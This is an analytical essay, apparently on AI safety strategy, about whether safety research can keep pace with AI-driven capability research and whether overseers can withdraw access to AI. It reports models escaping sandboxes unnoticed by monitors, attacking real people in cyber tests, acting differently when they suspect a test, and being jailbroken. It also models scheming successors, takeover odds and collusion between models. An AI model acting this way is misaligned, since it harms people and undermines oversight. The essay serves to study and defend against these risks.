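Suppose AI makes 60 percent of safety research ten times faster, while the other 40 percent stays at its current speed because it depends on human judgement, such as deciding whether a test really measures honesty. Safety research as a whole then becomes about 2.2 times faster (1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06)). If AI can also make 90 percent of capability research ten times faster, capability research as a whole becomes about 5.3 times faster (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09)).

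AI help speeds up both safety research and the development of more powerful AI, but it may change which finishes first. Suppose that at the old pace, a company was five years from building a model it couldn't control and four years from learning how to control it. With AI help, it builds the model in about 11 months but takes about 22 months to learn how to control it.

More capable AI makes the difference larger:

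| How much faster AI does its part | Speed-up of safety research (60% automated) | Speed-up of capability research (90% automated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 2.5 | 10 |

Safety research in this example can never run more than 2.5 times faster, however good the AI becomes, because the human part alone takes 40 percent of the original time. The company would gain more by shrinking that part than by improving the AI. If new ways of checking let AI speed up 80 percent of the work, the original AI, which does its share ten times faster, would make safety research 3.6 times faster. Alternatively, doubling the number of people who make the judgements would make it about 3.8 times faster, provided they could divide the judgements between them.

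Nobody has measured the 60 and 90 percent figures, and 90 may be too high. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck in AI research generally, and it names compute as another limit.

### What developers have disclosed

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so better choices of task may explain some of the improvement.

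The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Inference code has fairly clear standards of success, so a task can be easy to score and still hard to automate.

Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the research judgement of its Codex agents and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that the agents had helped to produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If they lose it, people could do a smaller share of the work in safety research too, although they would still have to decide whether to trust the AI's judgement.

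The Rundown AI also reports that METR, an outside group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI help probably explained most of the increase. By Amdahl's law, a company would work 1.9 times as fast if AI made about half of its work ten times faster.

METR didn't run a controlled experiment for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Rundown AI cautions that the gains may not carry over to research whose goals are less clear. Much safety research is like this, so it may have sped up less.

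Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" here means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate, which is a weakness.

Anthropic also disclosed that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These figures cover one week at one company, and neither gives the share of the agents' own labour that went to safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down.

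### Measures that would tilt the balance

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter can't bind their employers, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures at the company in November.

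Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also set a waiting period: for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

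The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small largely because other research continues during the delay. Lermen cites an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that starts six weeks late needs about 11 percent less compute to reach the same level.

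The waiting period causes a longer delay if Anthropic keeps it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. Lifland's median estimate is that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei also suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but even the longest delay is less than half of the 11 months by which safety research finished late in the Amdahl example.

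In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be a large sacrifice for Anthropic, but a company can give up much of its lead with little effect on how soon somebody builds a dangerous model.

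The waiting period could also shift the AI's work toward safety. It covers only capability research, so Anthropic could have a new model do two weeks of safety research first. The benefit depends on how much better the new model is than the old one at safety research. But Anthropic would be taking safety advice from the model just after training it, when the company knows least about the model and has little evidence about its motives.

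The labour that a restriction frees doesn't automatically go to safety. In August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the analysed training and experiments. OpenAI found that a rise in the allocation to other models offset about 85 percent of this fall, which suggests that researchers had found other uses for the chips.

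Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which would leave less room for this kind of substitution. Anthropic says compute is also one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A cap that exempted safety research could move labour towards it, but somebody would have to decide which experiments counted as safety.

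Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed tying progress on more powerful AI to progress on safety. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a model might become a much better researcher without crossing any limit.

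Staffing could matter as much as any of these rules. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. If safety research is limited by human judgement, those researchers may help safety more than a short delay would.

### Why a small share might be enough

Anthropic responds to concerns about the 6 percent by saying that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The August experiment on ten alignment failures supports this, since each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour. If a typical safety experiment needs a twentieth of the compute of a capability experiment, 6 percent of the compute is enough to run more experiments than the other 94 percent.

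This answer is good for research on small models but weaker when researchers have to confirm that a method works on the largest ones. Wen and colleagues, for example, found that their agents' method didn't clearly improve a commercial model. AI labour also needs compute, so a company that gives safety little of it can't have many agents working on safety.

Some capability research makes checking easier. In a debate, for example, a more capable critic may find errors that a weaker one misses. Models that are better at mathematics can also write more of the proofs that keep software secure. But Lermen points out that automated checking requires an overseer people can rely on, and alignment researchers are still trying to produce one.

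Capability research can also make models harder to monitor. Developers look for bad intentions in the reasoning that models write out before answering, but researchers have already trained some models to reason partly in internal signals instead of words. An AI asked to make models more efficient might adopt such a method for good reasons, and its overseers would lose one way to monitor its successor.

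Defensive work also has the advantage that people will pay for it. Mozilla benefits when a model finds flaws in Firefox, and a bank would have reason to buy the same service even if it had never heard of misaligned AI. Developers can therefore do some of this work for profit rather than out of concern for safety. They may also have some commercial reasons to be careful with their own models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

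But customers mostly buy protection from threats they already recognise. A bank has much less reason to pay for a test that detects scheming in an unreleased model.

### Who gains from a stronger successor

For the overseers, any extra power that the AI's labour gives a misaligned successor counts towards the AI's gains (*a*). That power may not be a gain for the model that did the work.

Suppose the model in the running example has a 3 percent chance of winning a conflict. It then helps to build a successor that will replace it. The successor has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, a 10 percent chance of sharing the model's goals and a 40 percent chance of having some other misaligned goal. If it is misaligned, it has a 20 percent chance of taking control. The overseers' risk of losing control to the successor is:

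(10 percent + 40 percent) × 20 percent = 10 percent

The chance of a takeover that serves the first model's goals is only:

10 percent × 20 percent = 2 percent

The model's capability research has made both it and its overseers worse off. The overseers' risk has more than tripled, and the model's prospects have fallen from 3 to 2 percent. The model would gain only if the successor had more than a 15 percent chance of sharing its goals, since 15 percent of 20 percent is 3 percent.

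If the successor turned out to be aligned, people would gain a great deal, because they could give it the safety research they couldn't trust a schemer to do. A schemer with incompatible goals would lose. But people would first have to establish that the successor was aligned, and that judgement is part of the safety research that AI speeds up least.

If a stronger successor would hurt both a schemer and its overseers, both benefit from slower capability research. The schemer might therefore accept a deal that postponed its replacement. But a company might not be able to offer that deal if it expected its rivals to continue their capability research.

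## Whether trust and dependence can be withdrawn

A company that would lose too much by postponing its next model may still be able to limit its current one. In the running example, new access raised the model's chance of winning a conflict (*p*) by 1.8 percentage points in December. If the company can cancel that access in an afternoon and carry on working, it can quickly reverse the gain. If cancelling it would stop half the company's projects, managers will be tempted to delay, and the model will keep the gain until they act.

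### Permission, reliance and belief

Permission is what overseers allow an AI to do, such as changing code on a company's servers. They can formally revoke it at any time. Reliance is how hard it would be for them to do without the AI, and it grows as they integrate the AI into more of their work. Belief is their confidence that the AI is safe, which is hard to revise without an incident because ordinary good work gives them no reason to reconsider it.

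All three affect whether a company will actually take access back. Let *q* be the probability the company gives to its model being a schemer, *Δp* the amount by which withdrawing the access would lower *p*, *L* the loss if the AI won, and *K* the cost of withdrawal. If a schemer would sooner or later use its chance, withdrawal is worthwhile when:

*q* × *Δp* × *L* > *K*

With *q* at 10 percent and *Δp* at 1.8 points, the company should withdraw the access if the loss would be more than about 560 times the cost of withdrawal. After another year of good work, reliance might triple that cost and growing confidence might halve *q*, which would raise the threshold to more than 3,300 times the original cost. A lasting loss of human control would far exceed that threshold for humanity as a whole, but the company would bear only part of the loss and all of the cost of withdrawal.

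Permission is easiest to reverse when people hold the controls, can cancel one kind of access without cancelling the rest, and make access expire unless somebody renews it. Even then, cancelling access doesn't undo what the AI has already done with it. To keep reliance reversible, a company needs a tested substitute. It could run one team without the AI for a week each quarter and measure how much work gets done. This would also slow the loss of employees' skills. Belief is easier to revise if the company writes down beforehand which results would lower its confidence in the AI, and lets outsiders judge whether they have appeared.

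### The withdrawal of June 2026

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and that by the end of that Friday, 12 June, nobody outside the company could use either. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the models. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, the department reportedly acted after Amazon told the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5.

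CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. It received the order on Friday afternoon, and AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) appeared before eleven that night. A developer can evidently revoke permission within hours, at least when it is under a legal order and the model doesn't resist.

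Customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two most capable Claude models. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could go back to what they had been using on Monday. Neither new model could have served as a backup for the other, because they are two configurations of the same model, according to Anthropic (2026).

The pressure to restore them doesn't seem to have come mainly from dependence. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and wanted the models back as soon as possible, as any company would want its best product back on sale. It said it objected to the procedure, and accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. On 26 June, the government allowed selected government organisations to use Mythos 5 again, which suggests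 that some agencies wanted it, though they had managed without it for two weeks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the jailbreak. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's announcement that access would begin to return the next day.

This is encouraging evidence that permission to use a model can be withdrawn, but it is weak evidence about reliance, because three days is too short for anyone to build a business around a model. The order also left Anthropic's American staff free to use the models, so it didn't test what would happen if a laboratory lost its own best AI. The government withdrew the models because of a jailbreak, not because it suspected them of scheming. If it had worried about the models' own goals, fixing the jailbreak would not have been enough, and the models might have stayed offline much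 longer.

More precise controls would have made the withdrawal less disruptive. A client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to assess whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality on 12 June, it might have withdrawn the models from some users and kept them running for everyone else.

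Two later withdrawals lasted longer or affected more of an organisation's own work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests in August, after AI agents with internet access acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened limits on internet access, added monitoring during tests, and reviewed how it designs them before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October. The institute went without its most sensitive testing for about two months and then gave the agents narrower permissions than before.

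OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model, also in August, is better evidence about how much researchers inside a laboratory rely on a model. Researchers apparently moved most of the freed computing power to other models within a week, though this doesn't show how much worse their results were.

### How much the laboratories depend on AI

Reliance has grown quickly since early 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The Decoder reports that the company's leaders put the share above 90 percent when scripts and experimental code are included, and it quotes an employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. Anthropic also found that customers who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

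The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, which the company thinks is also a little high. But the amount of code still matters for reliance, because someone has to maintain it. An engineer who had to check the code without AI would have eight times as much to read.

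Claude now does some of that checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that an automated Claude reviewer examines every proposed change before it enters the codebase. A retrospective test found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai service, so it is useful as an extra check but a weak replacement for other kinds of review. If Anthropic stopped trusting Claude, it would lose the main author of its code and one of its reviewers at the same time.

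METR's figure of 1.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic allows a rough estimate of what withdrawal would cost. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI help explains about 80 percent of the acceleration. Without AI, the rate would then be about 1.2 times the historical one:

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

Without AI, Anthropic's progress would slow by about 38 percent. In three months, it would do what an equally fast rival still using AI does in less than two. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, which would reduce the slowdown to about 23 percent. Both calculations assume that people could immediately return to working as they did before, which is optimistic for anyone who hasn't written code in five months.

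These are large setbacks in a race, but a company could survive them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the model "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers. While that remains true, people can finish the work without it, though slowly. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, which suggests that people would be reluctant to try.

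### Automation bias

People who work with a reliable machine tend to accept its output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Overseers who stop checking an AI's work also stop collecting the evidence that might change their minds about trusting it.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools in office work. Those more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, while those more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether trust in the AI caused people to think less critically.

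In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. Some of the difference may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, since no group worked without AI. Still, the training didn't protect the doctors from the wrong advice, even though they were free to reject it.

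AI reviewers can have a similar weakness. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, for example, AI judges summarised objections instead of checking them. Replacing tired engineers with AI therefore doesn't guarantee careful review.

Automation bias can make an AI's record appear to improve when the AI hasn't changed. Suppose 5 of every 100 patches it writes are flawed. Careful reviewers find four of them, so the company records a 4 percent error rate. A year later, the reviewers have relaxed and find only one of the five. The recorded rate drops to 1 percent, so managers trust the AI more and feel justified in relaxing review further, although four flawed patches now get through instead of one.

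Planted errors can show whether human reviewers, as well as AI critics, are catching fewer flaws. If reviewers go from finding 16 of 20 planted errors a month to finding 4, managers know that the reviewers have got worse. The test takes little effort, and it doesn't depend on the AI's motives as long as the AI can't tell which errors people planted.

### Whether belief follows the evidence

In June 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Mythos 5 as "very low", and corrected a summary that had called it "low". The following month, AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the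 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This shows that overseers can't rely on a model's answers about what it would do, though it doesn't show that Mythos 5 was a schemer.

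By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic did revise its belief in response to evidence, but only after real people had been affected. The tests it ran before release had not been enough to prompt the change.

The company kept the rating at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and some of the evidence had improved. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the model was less inclined to break out of its test environment. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's article on the launch.

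But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested. In one AISI test before release, it considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, which counted only cases where signals inside the network linked the suspicion to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts met this standard, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

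The effect could be minor. If 1,000 audits turned up 11 cases of misbehaviour, all among the 570 in which suspicion played no part, the rate in those 570 would be 1.9 percent, compared with 1.1 percent overall. That difference would probably not change a safety rating. The effect would be much more serious if the model recognised nearly all the high-stakes scenarios as tests, since Anthropic would then know very little about how it behaves in a real one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

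Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its argument that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. The report offers four claims against hidden, pervasive misalignment, one of which is that earlier Anthropic models gave little sign of it. That claim extends trust in earlier models to new ones, although the other three rest on how the company trained and tested the new models.

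Outside reviewers could make such beliefs easier to revise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and that the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR also saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the same report. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a conclusion the company had not reached. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment but describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes".

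### Monitoring gets harder as models improve

Much of the confidence in current models rests on monitoring what they do. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one frontier AI review another's actions and written reasoning, so they rely on AI for oversight too. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

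One of these properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to a news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning therefore has less of it to read than before.

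AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly defended sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. It refused to take part in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Where escape required the most complicated actions, the monitor caught nearly every attempt.

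AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reported that their own recent models are harder to monitor.

Overseers' belief in a model's safety can therefore be justified for one model but not for the next. A company might grant access because its monitor catches 90 percent of planted misbehaviour. If the monitor catches only 60 percent with the next model, misbehaviour is four times as likely to get through, and the access no longer has the same justification. Anthropic's decision to leave its rating unchanged in November is defensible, because the model behaved better in tests even as it became harder to monitor. However, the model may have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. Here too, it would be safer to reduce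 access automatically than to wait for managers to change their minds.

### Whether competing models make any one replaceable

Optimists can reply that no single AI is indispensable when several companies sell models of similar ability. A company that stops trusting Claude can move its work to GPT or Gemini and lose a few weeks instead of most of its AI labour. The cost of withdrawal (*K*) then stays low however much the company relies on AI in general, and a developer that knows its customers can leave has a reason to fix problems quickly. During the events of June and August, users switched to other models almost at once, which supports this reply.

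The reply is weaker if different developers' models have the same flaws. Järviniemi and colleagues found the problem most pronounced in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other developers. A customer who switched developers because of that incident might have ended up with a model that had the same fault.

Shared causes also change what a company should conclude when it catches a model scheming. Suppose two models each have a 10 percent chance of being schemers. If the chances are independent, the second model's chance stays at 10 percent after the first is caught, and switching to it is an obvious improvement. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a training method the whole industry uses, the second model's chance rises to about 53 percent. The company would then be moving its most sensitive work to an AI that is more likely than not to be scheming.

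Shared goals would be worse than shared flaws, because the replacement might protect the model it replaced. But models from different companies probably share goals less often than they share flaws. Two models that each want as many copies of themselves as possible have the same kind of goal, but they compete for the same computers, so either might willingly expose the other. Two models that want the same future for the world would have more reason to help each other.

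A replacement is also useful only if it is ready. The company has to give the new model access, connect it to the company's systems and learn where it makes mistakes, while deciding what to do about the first model. It could prepare by sending a tenth of its ordinary work to a rival's model throughout the year, and by keeping an older model and a few engineers able to run the most important systems without the first model or the rival's. These preparations cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so a company under competitive pressure is likely to cut them first.
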